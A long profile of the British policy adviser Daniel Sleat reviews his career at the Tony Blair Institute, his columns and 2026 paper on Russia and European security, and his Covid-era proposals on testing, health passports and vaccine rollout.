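# Daniel Sleat: Policy Career at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change

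## His roles and dates, according to biographical notes

Daniel Sleat is a British policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI, or "the Institute"), where he works on geopolitics, chiefly Russia and Europe. He came from Labour politics, where he worked for David Miliband and then Jack Straw, both former foreign secretaries. He was special adviser to Tony Blair for about five years, as a personal policy aide rather than a government appointee, and then ran a research unit. The Institute's staff page, *Daniel Sleat*, listed his title on 8 September 2026 as Senior Policy Advisor, Geopolitics (Europe and Global Trends).

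The Institute is a not-for-profit organisation that advises governments and publishes policy papers. Blair, Labour prime minister from 1997 to 2007, registered it as a company on 1 December 2016, and the Tony Blair Institute (2016) announced that he would be its sole owner and take no salary. He planned to merge four operations into it: the Africa Governance Initiative, the Tony Blair Faith Foundation, his Middle East initiative and the work of a commercial arm that had advised governments (Tony Blair Institute, *Tony Blair Announcement on New Organisation*, 2016). Rampen (2016) reported in *Tony Blair unveils not-for-profit institute* that he was also adding a body for the political "centre ground", which would have its own policy unit and serve practising politicians. Blair said there were already enough think tanks. Policy staff have managers between them and Blair. Benedict Macon-Cooney,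 the chief policy strategist, is responsible for policy output, including geopolitics, according to edie's conference biography, *Benedict Macon-Cooney*. The chief global affairs officer is in charge of policy, communications and politics, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Patrick Loughran*. Some staff also work directly for Blair, as Sleat did for years.

### Four short notes

Most of what is known about Sleat's career before 2022 comes from biographical notes of a few lines each. His employer publishes one. The other three, all titled *Daniel Sleat*, come from organisations that carried his articles or invited him to speak: Lockdown University, an online lecture series; Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank; and City AM, a London business newspaper.

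| Note | Date | Post | Details found only there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institut Montaigne | Undated, probably 2017 to about 2020 | Special Advisor to the Institute | Support on "briefing, research and policy" |
| Lockdown University | April 2022 | Head of the research unit, formerly special adviser | Degrees, Miliband campaign, Straw job and its years, length of the special adviser job |
| City AM | Undated, online in 2026 | Senior policy adviser on global trends | None |
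| Tony Blair Institute | As of 8 September 2026 | Senior Policy Advisor, Geopolitics | Turkey forum, Iran visit, constitutional reform, "two cabinet ministers" |

Institut Montaigne's note places Sleat at the Tony Blair Institute, which did not exist before December 2016, and uses a job title that he seems to have given up around 2020. It was therefore probably written between those dates, although an old description can stay on a website for years. The Lockdown University note is easier to date because it belongs to a lecture and refers to "Sir Tony", and Blair's knighthood dates from the turn of 2022.

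Biographical notes like these usually begin as text from the person or the employer, so they are not independent evidence, and agreement between two of them is weaker support than it looks. Lockdown University was also on friendly terms with the Institute. In the transcript of *The War in Ukraine* (Sleat and Maisel, 2022), Carly Maisel, the philanthropy executive who interviewed Sleat there, ends by thanking the Institute for its partnership.

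### King's College, Miliband and Straw

Sleat took a degree in history and German at King's College London, then did postgraduate study there in international relations. Lockdown University is the only source for this and gives no years.

It is also the only source for his work on the 2010 Labour leadership campaign of David Miliband, the former foreign secretary. The contest followed Labour's general election defeat in May and ended in September, when Miliband lost to his brother Ed, so the job can have lasted only a few months. Nobody has described what Sleat did in it.

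From 2010 to 2015 Sleat was an adviser to Jack Straw, who had been foreign secretary under Blair and justice secretary under Gordon Brown. Straw was out of government throughout, and a January 2014 AFP report carried by MTV Lebanon called him an "opposition Labour party MP". While in opposition, Straw co-chaired a British-Turkish forum and the all-party parliamentary group on Iran, and in the autumn of 2014 he chaired the House of Commons Governance Committee, as UK Parliament's *Mr Jack Straw* shows. No source connects Sleat with the committee, but the Institute credits him with a part in the Turkish and Iranian work.

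The Institute sums up these years by saying that he "worked with two cabinet ministers", but neither Miliband nor Straw sat in the cabinet after May 2010. The Institute most likely means these two men and left out the word "former", which Lockdown University uses for Straw. Sleat could have had an earlier job under the Labour government, but the Lockdown University note goes back to his first degree and lists no such job.

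### The Turkish forum

The Institute says Sleat "helped set up the first UK-Turkey bilateral forum", but does not name the forum. The description fits the Turkish-British Tatlıdil Forum, whose first meeting was in Oxfordshire on 7–9 October 2011, according to the Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the VI. Meeting of Tatlıdil Forum* (2017). Sleat was working with Straw at the time, and Straw was one of the forum's chairs.

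The Turkish Embassy in London's *TURKISH-BRITISH TATLI DIL FORUM* traces the idea to a 2011 visit to Britain by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then Turkey's prime minister. It describes a yearly gathering of politicians, academics, journalists, artists and business people, of a kind the two countries had not had before, which supports the word "first". Straw and Yaşar Yakış, a former Turkish foreign minister, chaired the second meeting in Istanbul in October 2012. Delegates discussed relations between the two countries, the Arab uprisings and the financial crisis in the European Union. Aybet, who took part, understood its purpose as deepening relations outside official channels (*Can Britain and Turkey shape Europe's outreach through 'sweet talk'?*).

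Declassified UK, an investigative news site, gave a harsher account. It named the arms makers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce among the forum's funders and Shell and BP among its corporate backers. It concluded that the British establishment uses the forum to promote commercial and military interests in Turkey. It also quoted a statement that the forum was not a government body and had only limited money from the Foreign Office.

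These accounts confirm that the forum existed and was new, and that Sleat's employer helped to lead it, but they do not mention Sleat. Because two governments launched the forum, an adviser to one of its chairs may have played a large or small part in the preparations, and the Institute's wording is consistent with either.

### The visit to Tehran

The Institute also says that Sleat helped set up "the first UK parliamentary visit to Iran in a decade". This must be the January 2014 visit, when Straw went to Tehran with the Conservative MP Ben Wallace (his co-chair of the Iran group), the Conservative peer Lord Lamont and the Labour MP Jeremy Corbyn. *Visit by UK Parliament's APPG for Iran*, from the British Group of the IPU, an international union of parliaments, gives the dates as 6–10 January. The four met the foreign minister and President Rouhani's chief of staff, among others, and recommended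 on their return that Britain restore full relations quickly.

Straw explained the arrangements to MPs three weeks later, in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014). His side had worked closely with the Foreign Office, and the daily emails went to and from Iran's non-resident chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who stood in for an ambassador while the embassies were shut. The party's flights cost about £6,600. The British Group of the IPU paid £5,000 and a donor paid the rest, about £400 a head, while the Iranian parliament covered the costs in Tehran. An adviser in Straw's office is an obvious candidate for having handled the correspondence and the money, but Straw's answer named only the British and Iranian diplomats and none of his aides.

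Sleat is also absent from the British Group's report and from the Foreign Office papers on the visit. This does not contradict the Institute's account, which says only that he helped to set up the visit, not that he travelled. His remark in the 2022 lecture that he knew Wallace, by then defence secretary, and thought him excellent is consistent with that account.

However, "in a decade" is wrong. At the same committee hearing, Wallace called himself the last British MP to have visited, in 2008, and Mike Gapes recalled leading a Foreign Affairs Committee group there in 2007. In papers released as *FOI 0391-17*, the Foreign Office said only that this was the first British parliamentary delegation since the embassy closed in November 2011. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *British lawmakers visit Tehran* (2014) reported the same, and VOA's *British MPs Meet Zarif in Iran to Boost Diplomatic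 Ties* (2014) called it the first such visit "in years". The decade figure may have come from Straw's own previous trip to Tehran, which Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty dated to 2003.

### When he joined Blair

According to Lockdown University's written note, Sleat had been "with Tony Blair Institute for seven years". The lecture it accompanied took place on Tuesday 19 April 2022, which Maisel correctly called day 55 of the war in Ukraine, if the day of the invasion, 24 February, counts as day one. Seven years would put Sleat at the Institute in April 2015, about twenty months before it existed. The Institute was less than five and a half years old on the day of the lecture, so ordinary rounding can't explain the figure.

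Introducing him aloud, Maisel said slightly differently that he had been "with Tony Blair for seven years". That wording fits the dates, because Blair already had a large staff in 2015. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Tony Blair staff announcement* (2016), dated 20 September, Blair told staff that the organisations he had built over nine years employed around 200 people, and that he would bring the organisations together. He would close his consultancy, Tony Blair Associates, and wind up the company structures known as Firerush and Windrush. When he registered the Institute that December, he transferred one of those companies, Windrush Ventures Limited, to it. The transfer brought in about £8 million in reserves and was also meant to maintain operations, including existing staff contracts.

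Someone employed by Windrush Ventures in 2015 could therefore have moved to the Institute without a break and naturally counted the earlier years as service at the Institute. It is not known whether Sleat was such an employee. He may have worked for another of Blair's organisations, and no note names an employer between Straw and the Institute.

The end of Sleat's job with Straw supports the same date. Lockdown University dates the end of the job to 2015, and Straw left the Commons at the general election that May. If Sleat had joined Blair only when the Institute opened, he would have had a gap of about a year and a half that the notes don't explain. The best estimate is therefore that he went to work for Blair in spring or summer 2015, and the Institute followed at the end of 2016 or in early 2017.

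### Special adviser, head of research, geopolitics

If his five years as special adviser began in 2015, they would have ended in about 2020, and he would have led the research unit for roughly two years by the time of the lecture. These dates are inferred, but they are consistent with the Institute's statement that he "spearheaded" its response to Covid-19, which began in 2020.

The biographical notes contain few details about the special adviser job. Lockdown University describes Sleat as an adviser to Blair and Institut Montaigne describes him as an adviser to the Institute, though the difference probably meant little in practice. Only Institut Montaigne lists his duties, which it gives as "briefing, research and policy". Sleat spoke briefly about the work in 2022, while explaining how Vladimir Putin's officials could have misled him about Ukraine. Speaking as an adviser himself, he said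 that honest advice was among the hardest things to give. He also said that his reading of Putin drew on conversations with experts and particularly with Blair, who, as prime minister, had dealt with Putin.

The research unit belonged to the Institute's policy division. Maisel listed its subjects as the renewal of progressive politics, geopolitics and support for the executive chairman (Blair's present title), so Sleat remained involved in Blair's own work after his promotion. By then he had staff, including a China specialist. The Institute confirms that he led a team of researchers on progressive politics, but only Lockdown University gives his title as "head of the research unit".

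At some point he also worked with Blair for what the Institute calls "client countries", meaning governments it advises. One project concerned "deep constitutional reform". The Institute does not specify the country, the year, the outcome or Sleat's contribution. This is the hardest item in his biography to assess because there is no public event to compare it with, unlike the items on Turkey and Iran.

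Sleat moved from running the unit to his present post after April 2022 and no later than 2026, when City AM described him as a senior policy adviser on global trends. The Institute now refers to the progressive-politics team in the past tense and puts Russia first among his subjects, particularly how its domestic developments shape its foreign relations. The Institute's staff page from September 2026 is the latest dated evidence of his post.

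## His signed writing on Russia, Ukraine and European security

Most of Sleat's signed work since 2022 is about Russia. His City AM author page lists twelve articles, and eight of the ten most recent deal with Russia, its war in Ukraine or Nato. In July 2026 he and the academic Jade McGlynn published a long paper on Russia's future. He thought Russia was weak throughout these years, but he changed his mind about how that would affect its behaviour. In February 2022 he expected economic weakness to give Vladimir Putin strong reasons to avoid a war. By 2026 he was arguing that weakness makes Russia more disruptive.

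### A losing hand

The earliest of Sleat's Russia columns, *Russia is overplaying its hand to try and force the West*, appeared in City AM on 22 February 2022, two days before the invasion. Sleat argued that Putin wanted a friendlier government in Kyiv without fighting for one, and was threatening war to frighten the West into concessions. He doubted that Putin wanted war itself, mostly for economic reasons. Russians' real incomes had fallen by almost 10 per cent since 2014, and sanctions could cut Russia off from the dollar, the SWIFT payments system and future gas sales. China would not simply absorb the losses, because it had its own economic interests in Europe to protect. Sleat advised Western governments to discuss Ukraine's Nato membership as part of their wider relations with Russia, without conceding too much out of fear.

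He had not ruled out an invasion, but he had wrongly written that Russia did not want one. His estimate of the harm to Russia was more accurate. On 30 September, in City AM's *As Vladimir Putin raises the stakes, he reveals a losing hand*, he cited his February column's judgment that invasion was the worst outcome for Moscow. He now argued that Putin attacked when pressure on Kyiv failed to produce concessions, but he did not explain why Putin went ahead with so much to lose.

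Soon after Putin called up 300,000 men and announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, Sleat concluded that Russia could not win the war but could not accept losing it, an argument he repeated that winter. He thought the call-up might prolong the fighting, but would also make the war felt by Russians who had so far watched a professional army fight at a distance. Putin now faced both opponents of the war and nationalists who wanted him to fight it harder, which Sleat called the most vulnerable position of Putin's presidency.

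In December, Sleat's City AM article *Putin's war with Ukraine is unwinnable* was more careful than its headline. He wrote that Russia could not achieve its original aim of conquering the whole country, but judged that Ukraine lacked the equipment to retake all its territory. He argued that Ukraine's allies should arm it properly if they believed it could win, and keep a negotiated end available, with Ukraine taking the lead, if the next phases looked long and costly. His caution was justified, as by 2024 he was reporting that Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive had missed its main objectives.

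City AM credited his colleagues with help on four of these eight columns. Jacob Delorme, a political researcher at the Institute, helped with all four.

### Putin's prospects in 2023

In *Finland's accession to Nato backs Russia in a corner*, written when Finland joined in April 2023, Sleat described Putin as weakened, perhaps fatally, but gave reasons to expect him to stay in power. Putin had no obvious successor, and a new leader would inherit the same war, with no better way to fight it and no acceptable way to withdraw. Sleat wrote that Russia and the West were "stuck with Putin" for the time being. He wanted more support for Ukraine's coming offensive, and for Moldova and Georgia, which he thought could become the next targets of Russian interference.

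He went further after Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary group, sent his men towards Moscow that June and then backed down in a deal mediated by Belarus. In *A successor to Putin is just as likely to be an aggressor*, Sleat saw no immediate threat to Putin. But he took the mutiny as the final sign that Putin was "not likely to outlast the Ukraine war", which had become too disastrous and costly for him to recover from.

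The standfirst, the short summary above the article, presented this likelihood as a certainty, calling the mutiny "proof" that Putin "won't survive the war". It refers to Sleat in the third person, so an editor probably wrote it. The headline's claim that any successor would be equally aggressive also goes beyond his text. Sleat wrote only that he saw no candidate likely to be more moderate than Putin. He proposed that the West use Telegram, the messaging service, to reach Russians who wanted a different future, though he accepted that the West had little influence inside Russia.

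Prigozhin's plane crashed two months after the mutiny. In City AM's *Prigozhin’s believed assassination is a sign of a weak, desperate Putin*, Sleat interpreted the crash as a killing ordered out of weakness and called Putin's tenure "increasingly unsustainable". The word "desperate" comes from the headline; Sleat himself described Putin's actions as "calculated". He also recalled predicting, on the morning of the mutiny, that it would finish both Wagner and Prigozhin. That prediction is not in his June column, which describes Prigozhin leaving for exile and his men possibly joining the regular army, so Sleat must have made it elsewhere.

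In his 2023 columns, Sleat argued that the war was destroying Putin's position, but also that Putin had no viable rival and a security apparatus that kept his critics from organising. He never explained how Putin would fall despite these obstacles.

In July, between the two Wagner columns, Sleat looked for signs of Russian decline abroad. President Erdoğan had dropped Turkey's objection to Sweden joining Nato, and in *As Turkey hitches itself to Nato and the EU*, Sleat concluded that Turkey wanted to be on the winning side and had decided that side was Nato. But he also thought progress towards American support for Turkey's defence sector had probably swayed Erdoğan. If so, the episode is weak evidence about Russia, because a government can change its vote in return for a concession without changing its view of who will win. The 2026 paper lists Turkey among the countries through which Russia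 obtains technology restricted by sanctions.

### From Russia's troubles to Europe's

In the last of the columns, *Nato needs enhanced capabilities, not just more funding*, Sleat argued that Europe depended too heavily on the United States, which might reduce its role by choice or be forced to by tensions with China. The column is undated, but it refers to a British defence spending pledge made that week and to the Senate passing the American aid package for Ukraine, which puts it in late April 2024. Russian troops were advancing on parts of the front by then, and Sleat had stopped writing about Putin's fall.

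More money alone would not solve this. The European Union's members and Britain had about two million military personnel on paper, but those forces had little ability to work together. Sleat therefore wanted European governments to plan and buy jointly, fast enough to keep up with changes such as drone warfare. He did not say who would decide what to buy, a question that usually causes problems for European defence plans.

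### The 2026 paper

On 7 July 2026 the Institute published *Russia After Ukraine*, a paper Sleat wrote with McGlynn of King's College London (Sleat, 2026). They argue that Russia is heading for neither collapse nor moderation. They expect a long period of "structural constraint", meaning lasting limits on the state from its population, finances, technology and institutions. Most of these limits are older than the war. Growth was already around 1 per cent a year between 2013 and 2019, according to World Bank data they cite.

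Labour is the tightest limit. Russia's working-age population has been shrinking since the early 2010s, and projections from the national statistics agency and the United Nations show it falling by about another 10 per cent by the mid-2030s. The war took men into the army and drove others abroad. By the end of 2024 companies were short of about 2.2 million workers, according to a Carnegie article cited in the footnotes. Factories, the army, the police and the security services now compete for the same people, which pushes up wages, and the state pays much of the cost.

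Defence and security already take 6 to 7 per cent of Russia's GDP and roughly 35 to 40 per cent of its federal budget, which leaves less for infrastructure and social spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put military spending alone at 7.1 per cent of GDP for 2024. The occupied parts of Ukraine add to the cost, because Moscow has to police, subsidise and rebuild them.

Immigration would be the obvious remedy for the labour shortage, but the government has encouraged nationalism hostile to migrants. The paper is inconsistent about whether migration is falling. According to one chapter, arrivals from former Soviet countries fell by about 20 per cent in the first half of 2024, but according to a later one, migration from Central Asia has increased. Both could be true of different periods, but the paper gives no dates for the increase, so it is hard to tell how much migration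 still eases the shortage.

Technology also limits Russia's options. Russia spends about 1 per cent of GDP on research and development, against roughly 3 per cent in the United States, and before 2022 its industry relied on foreign machine tools and semiconductors. It now gets many of these from China or through third countries. The army makes do with refurbished Soviet equipment, simpler designs and large numbers of drones. Sleat and McGlynn expect Russia to be able to keep fighting this way, but not to catch up with leading militaries.

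The paper gives a political explanation for why a state short of workers, money and technology would become more aggressive. It argues that a government that bases its legitimacy on prosperity has a reason to reform when the economy struggles. Russia's government instead bases its legitimacy on resisting foreign enemies, so it can present hardship as proof that the enemies are real, while a retreat would undermine its claim to rule. The paper cites Russia's National Security Strategy of 2021 and Foreign Policy Concept of 2023, which describe the country as a distinct civilisation under pressure from outside. These documents are good evidence of how the government justifies itself, but weaker evidence of what its leaders would do if money ran short.

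Inside Russia, Sleat and McGlynn expect "brittleness". The national guard, built to control crowds, has had to send units to Ukraine. The police are losing officers to better-paid army contracts just as large numbers of traumatised veterans will be coming home. The state could manage any one of these problems, but the authors think the danger lies in several becoming acute at the same time.

They expect Russia to cause disruption abroad, because sabotage, cyber-attacks and political interference are cheap and hard to trace. Their main figure comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which counted 12 Russian sabotage and subversion attacks on European and American targets in Europe in 2023 and 34 in 2024. The count nearly tripled, but from a small base, over two years, in the middle of a war. The increase shows that Russia was using sabotage more,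 but not that shortages at home were the reason. Russia may have been retaliating for Western arms deliveries to Ukraine. If so, the attacks could decline after a settlement, contrary to the paper's prediction.

### What the authors advise

Sleat and McGlynn argue that governments should plan for a long contest. They want Nato and EU members to agree in advance which attacks call for a joint response, prepare the legal and financial measures, and name attackers faster. Members should give priority to protecting power networks, undersea cables, financial clearing systems and election administration. The two also argue that nuclear threats have become so routine that governments should watch the movement and readiness of Russian forces instead of the rhetoric. They want governments to judge military aid to Ukraine partly by the strain it puts on Russia.

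Exposed states in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia are advised to treat cyber-defence, secure elections and the fight against corruption as part of national security. Businesses are advised to price in Russian risk permanently and to check supply chains that run through Turkey, the Caucasus or Central Asia for sanctions evasion.

In the preface, McGlynn writes that the West is wrong to treat Russia as a rational actor waiting for the right incentives, yet the paper's advice on deterrence is to impose consequences that would change Russia's "cost-benefit calculation". These positions are consistent if Moscow weighs the costs of individual sabotage operations but not of its overall hostility to the West. The authors seem to believe something like this, since they also write that Russia's tolerance of risk is not irrational, but they never explain the distinction.

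### Two other studies of post-war Russia

In *Belligerent and Beleaguered*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in March, Rumer (2026) also expects a weakened and more dangerous Russia however the war ends, and sees sabotage and interference as the biggest near-term threat to Europe. But he attributes this mainly to causes outside Russia's economy: the loss of the buffer territory that Russian strategists have prized since Napoleon's invasion, new long-range weapons on Russia's borders, and a Europe rearming as American support becomes doubtful. In his account, the Kremlin regards its campaign against Ukraine's European supporters as a response to their actions in the war, which supports the rival explanation for the rise in sabotage.

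Rumer's history also tests the claim that constraint does not produce moderation. Russia pulled back twice in the twentieth century, after 1917 and at the end of the Cold War, and Rumer attributes both retreats to catastrophic weakness at home. He thinks it possible, even likely, that Putin's successor will seek an opening to the West. Sleat and McGlynn could reply that today's pressures are far from catastrophic, and Rumer notes that Russian ambitions soon revived each time. Still, these precedents suggest that severe enough strain can produce moderation, and Sleat and McGlynn don't say how much it would take.

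The disagreement is sharper with *Hibernating Bear* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Researchers there examined why Russia had failed to intervene for its partners in Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria, Venezuela and Iran. They concluded that the war in Ukraine had left most of Russia's means of sending forces abroad intact but had made Moscow less willing to take risks elsewhere. They expect Russia's arms factories, already running at high tempo, to replace lost equipment quickly once the war ends. Sleat and McGlynn expect shortages of people and industrial capacity to limit any such recovery, and describe a constrained Russia as more tolerant of risk.

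These differences arise partly because CNAS studied military expeditions, while the Institute's paper is mostly about cheaper methods. But the researchers do disagree about how much a settlement matters. The CNAS researchers argue that terms which left Ukraine weak would free Russian troops and equipment for use elsewhere. Sleat and McGlynn concede that peace might free some capacity for disruption, but hold that the general pattern will be the same whether the war ends, freezes or continues. The CNAS position is more convincing on this point, because an army tied down in Ukraine poses different dangers to Russia's neighbours from one released from it, even if Russia's population and budget are the same in both cases.

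### Putin's survival

Putin was still in power more than three years after Sleat called the mutiny the beginning of his end. Stallard's *Vladimir Putin has no way out* (2026) described Kremlin footage from 3 July 2026 in which Putin, wearing fatigues, told his generals that Russia held the strategic initiative. On 5 December, RBC-Ukraine's *У Путіна анонсували рішення щодо продовження мирних переговорів* reported that Putin would soon decide on the form of further peace talks. The previous round, in Abu Dhabi in November, had produced a prisoner exchange but no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026).

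In June 2023, Sleat wrote that Putin was unlikely to outlast the war in Ukraine. He set no date and the war is still going on, so the forecast has not, strictly, failed. But his reason was that the war had already damaged Putin too much for him to recover, and that reason looks much weaker now that Putin has withstood three more years of it.

The 2026 paper does not repeat the forecast. Its main text does not name Putin, and the authors judge that the regime faces no imminent rupture. They treat the mutiny as a sign of divisions within the armed forces and the elite that Prigozhin's death left unresolved. They advise governments to prepare for different future leaderships, but no longer propose winning over Russian society through Telegram. They now describe many Russians as helping to spread the official story.

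Sleat also changed his view of how the war would affect Russians at home. In September 2022 he expected the call-up to bring the war into Russia's streets. In 2026 he and McGlynn wrote that the war had stayed remote for much of the population, especially in the big cities, because the state relied on paid volunteers and recruited heavily in poorer regions. They now expect Ukrainian strikes inside Russia to gradually make the war feel less remote.

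Part of Sleat's later argument appeared in the column he published two days before the 2022 invasion. He wrote that Putin's vision of a great Russia served to justify tighter security and economic sacrifice at home. At the time he treated this as a motive for threatening war, but four years later it had become his main reason for expecting confrontation to continue.

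## Public services, technology and AI: what can be credited to him

Sleat's clearest statement on technology in government is in an interview about Covid-19 that he and a colleague gave in December 2020. No known article or paper on AI carries his name, though one could be among the 77 publications that the Tony Blair Institute counts on his staff page. The Institute has published a great deal about AI in public services, but the known bylines are other people's.

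His own work came closest to that programme during the pandemic. The Institute says he "spearheaded" its response, and many of its proposals, such as a health passport and an identifier for every citizen, would have changed how the British state collects and uses data.

### The December 2020 interview

Institut Montaigne interviewed Sleat and Ryan Wain, also of the Tony Blair Institute, and printed their answers jointly, so readers can't tell who said what. Their main complaint was that no one in government had been in charge of testing. Early in the pandemic, the Tony Blair Institute had called for a minister for testing to bring together logistics, manufacturing, science and data. The government did not appoint one, and in their view the work ended up scattered. They now wanted a senior minister for vaccines in Britain, reporting to Boris Johnson, and another in France, reporting to Emmanuel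 Macron.

They also accused the British government of confusing "targets with a strategy". Testing capacity had started at about 5,000 people a day, and Matt Hancock, the health secretary, set a target of 500,000. Sleat and Wain thought the target had helped to focus effort, but that ministers had not worked out which tests suited which purposes. Their own account, at least as printed, wrongly describes antibody tests as a way of detecting the virus, when they mainly show past infection. The Institute had explained the difference correctly in a paper that summer, so the mistake may have arisen in speech or editing.

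Their most ambitious proposal was a digital health passport. Slovakia had tested its whole population and given those who tested negative a paper certificate that let them move about freely. Sleat and Wain wanted a mobile app that did the same and also covered vaccinations. People would use it to enter workplaces, sports grounds and cultural events, and to travel more easily between countries. The government would store every test result centrally so that it could see where the outbreaks were, at a time when many tests left no data.

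The two called Britain's contact-tracing app "non-functional". They said the government had wasted three to four months building its own when Google and Apple were offering ready-made infrastructure, and that the result was largely incompatible with the two companies' phones. In February 2021, however, an Institute article in City AM, *If the PM wants to make mass testing work*, cited estimates that the app could have prevented as many as 600,000 cases despite low take-up. These assessments probably concern different apps, because the government abandoned its first design in mid-2020 and launched a replacement that September using the Apple and Google system.

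They also pointed out that only about 30 per cent of people in the UK complied with two weeks of isolation, a problem that even a good app could not have solved. They praised Slovakia's mix of rewards and penalties but did not say what Britain's should be. In a later paper on reopening the economy, the Tony Blair Institute suggested a "testing wallet" that would pay people to take tests.

### Tests that were good enough

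Sleat and Wain argued that a less accurate test available immediately could save more lives than a perfect one that might never arrive. The Tony Blair Institute had set out the detailed case in its summer paper on mass testing, with a foreword signed by Blair and two senior Conservatives, William Hague and Jeremy Hunt. The institute estimated that up to 70 per cent of infected people had no symptoms. Britain mostly tested people with symptoms, so it was using less than half of its laboratory capacity, about 166,000 of a possible 338,000 tests a day.

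The Institute wanted to use the spare capacity in places such as care homes and schools, and then work up to regular tests for everyone. Laboratories could test more people by pooling, which means mixing a little of each of ten people's samples and testing the mixture. A negative result clears all ten people, and after a positive one the laboratory tests each sample separately. Pooling saves the most tests when infection is rare, and the paper put the rate at one person in 1,700. The Institute expected testing capacity to rise three- to fivefold almost at once.

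Much of the remaining testing would use rapid tests, which need no laboratory. One American antigen test detected 84 per cent of infections. The Institute proposed confirming positive results in a laboratory, but accepted that some infected people without symptoms would test negative. It argued that the existing system missed these people too.

That is a good answer if the tests are only meant to find infected people, because every case found is a gain. It is much weaker if a negative result also gets someone into an office or a stadium, as Sleat and Wain wanted, because a false negative then lets an infected person into places that would otherwise have been closed to them. Frequent testing would have reduced this risk, but they did not discuss how much risk was acceptable.

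The Institute's proposals also differed on where to keep the data. Sleat and Wain wanted it "stored centrally". The City AM article suggested leaving it on the user's phone, under the user's control, and showing venues only a risk rating instead of medical details. The two could be combined, with the health service keeping the record and the phone carrying a copy. But this would protect people's privacy only from venues, because the state would still know the result of every test.

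### The vaccine blueprint

Sleat and Wain told Institut Montaigne that "we" would be writing about vaccine strategy in the coming days. By early January 2021 the Tony Blair Institute had published *A Plan for Vaccine Acceleration*, and on 6 January it published *A Blueprint for Accelerated Vaccine Rollout*. Their remark suggests that at least one of the two men worked on the plan, which would fit the claim that Sleat led the Covid work. How much of either paper Sleat wrote is unknown. Blair signed the foreword to the blueprint and credited its proposals to "my Institute".

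Britain was giving about 300,000 doses a week. The blueprint called for 3 million a week by the end of January, 4 million by the end of February and 5 million by the end of March, enough to vaccinate most of the population by the third week of March. Blair said the supply of vaccines was largely outside the government's control, but the capacity to use them was "literally a matter of organisation and logistics". He wanted that capacity in place before the doses arrived.

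Most of the paper lists ways to build vaccination capacity. The Institute proposed vaccination stations modelled on the country's roughly 50,000 polling stations, and mobile units for areas without a centre. It wanted the NHS to drop a rule that excluded pharmacies unable to handle 1,000 doses a week. The NHS was recruiting 10,000 people to give the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, and the Institute asked for at least 30,000 more vaccinators, possibly including furloughed workers and volunteers. It also relayed an offer from BrewDog, a pub chain, to lend its closed bars and their refrigerators.

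The data proposals were simpler than the health passport. The government would publish a week-by-week plan of the doses it expected, and a public dashboard would show vaccinations in real time against a national target. Blair thought this openness would raise public confidence.

The acceleration proved largely feasible. According to a later Institute paper, close to 20 million people had received a first dose by 26 February, up from about a million at the start of January. That is an average of roughly 2.4 million a week. It is not good evidence of the Institute's influence, though, because two days before the blueprint appeared, Johnson had set a target of reaching 13.9 million people by mid-February, which already required more than 2 million doses a week. The Institute's higher figures also relied on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which was not yet approved.

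### An identifier for every citizen

The later paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *The New Necessary* (2021), was a plan for the next pandemic, with a foreword by Ara Darzi, a health expert at Imperial College London. It covers rebuilding the state more fully than the other Covid papers. The Institute argued that fragmented and outdated data systems had probably raised the death toll, and that the country should prepare for pandemics as it would for a military operation.

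Its central data proposal was a "unique and persistent identifier for each citizen", which people would use to see their own health data and prove their status to others. Test results would feed into both a health passport and a person's wider medical records. Researchers could pool trial data, which might speed up the approval of medicines, and health services would use algorithms to plan vaccine deliveries. The Institute promised encryption and said systems should never expose personal data without permission.

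The Institute also wanted the government to watch for early signs of an outbreak, such as more hospital visits or a jump in sales of medicines for certain symptoms. Officials could then test possible carriers and sequence any new virus. *Preparing for the Next Pandemic* (2021), a commentary the Institute issued the same day, set the goal of producing a vaccine within 100 days, compared with more than 300 for Covid-19.

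These proposals require a great deal of trust in the government. Monitoring medicine sales across a city does not require identifying anyone, but finding and testing early carriers does, and a permanent identifier makes it easier to link different sets of records. The paper said that getting "the design, governance and protections" right would be key, but it left open who would be allowed to link the records and for what purposes, which is the most contentious question.

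The Institute also wrongly expected proof of vaccination or a test to be essential for keeping cities and global travel open after the pandemic. Many countries introduced such health passports but later dropped them. The case for a lasting identifier therefore has to rest on its other uses, such as linking medical records.

The paper repeats the advice from Sleat and Wain's interview about not making the best the enemy of the good. This could reflect their work on the paper, but the proverb is too common to be strong evidence of it.

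### Labour and progressive politics

The Institute says Sleat's team of researchers worked on renewing progressive politics "around the world". His own published example, City AM's *To recreate a 1997 victory, Labour needs to find a clear path*, is about Britain. He wrote it in October 2022, when Liz Truss had been prime minister for five weeks and one poll put Labour 26 points ahead. He thought that even polls less favourable to Labour pointed to a landslide on the scale of Blair's first victory. He was interested in whether Labour would also win a mandate for radical change, and cited a Yonder poll in which 75 per cent of people thought the country had no plan for the future.

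Sleat was right about the landslide, which came in July 2024, but the question of a mandate has continued since the election. In a recent essay on the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagined State* page, Blair warns that Labour is "playing with fire" over its future and argues that Britain needs a new agenda.

According to its headline, the column was about how Labour could "do more – with less". The Institute now offers AI as a large part of the answer, but Sleat's opening argument is about polls and mandates and does not mention technology. Three weeks later he wrote another column on domestic policy, about men's mental health, while taking part in Movember, the annual men's health campaign. It ran in City AM under a headline about the need for "a change of heart" as well as new policy.

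### The Reimagined State

The Reimagined State is the Tony Blair Institute's programme for rebuilding government around AI and data. Under the programme, AI would let public services do more without a matching increase in staff or spending. Citizens would access services with a digital identity, departments would share platforms instead of each building its own, and officials would work from live data. The Institute gives examples from education and policing, and from health care, where it expects AI to make prevention and personalised treatment available at scale. It also warns, in a piece listed on the programme's page, that without well-governed data AI may expose the state's failings instead of fixing them.

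This has much in common with the Covid papers, which also attributed poor results to scattered data and proposed a single identifier. The Institute's interest in identity could easily have come from Blair, whose government legislated for national identity cards in 2006, so the overlap is not good evidence that Sleat's team supplied the idea. The clearest personal link between the two bodies of work is Wain, whom the Institute lists with Oliver Large on *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, published in January 2026.

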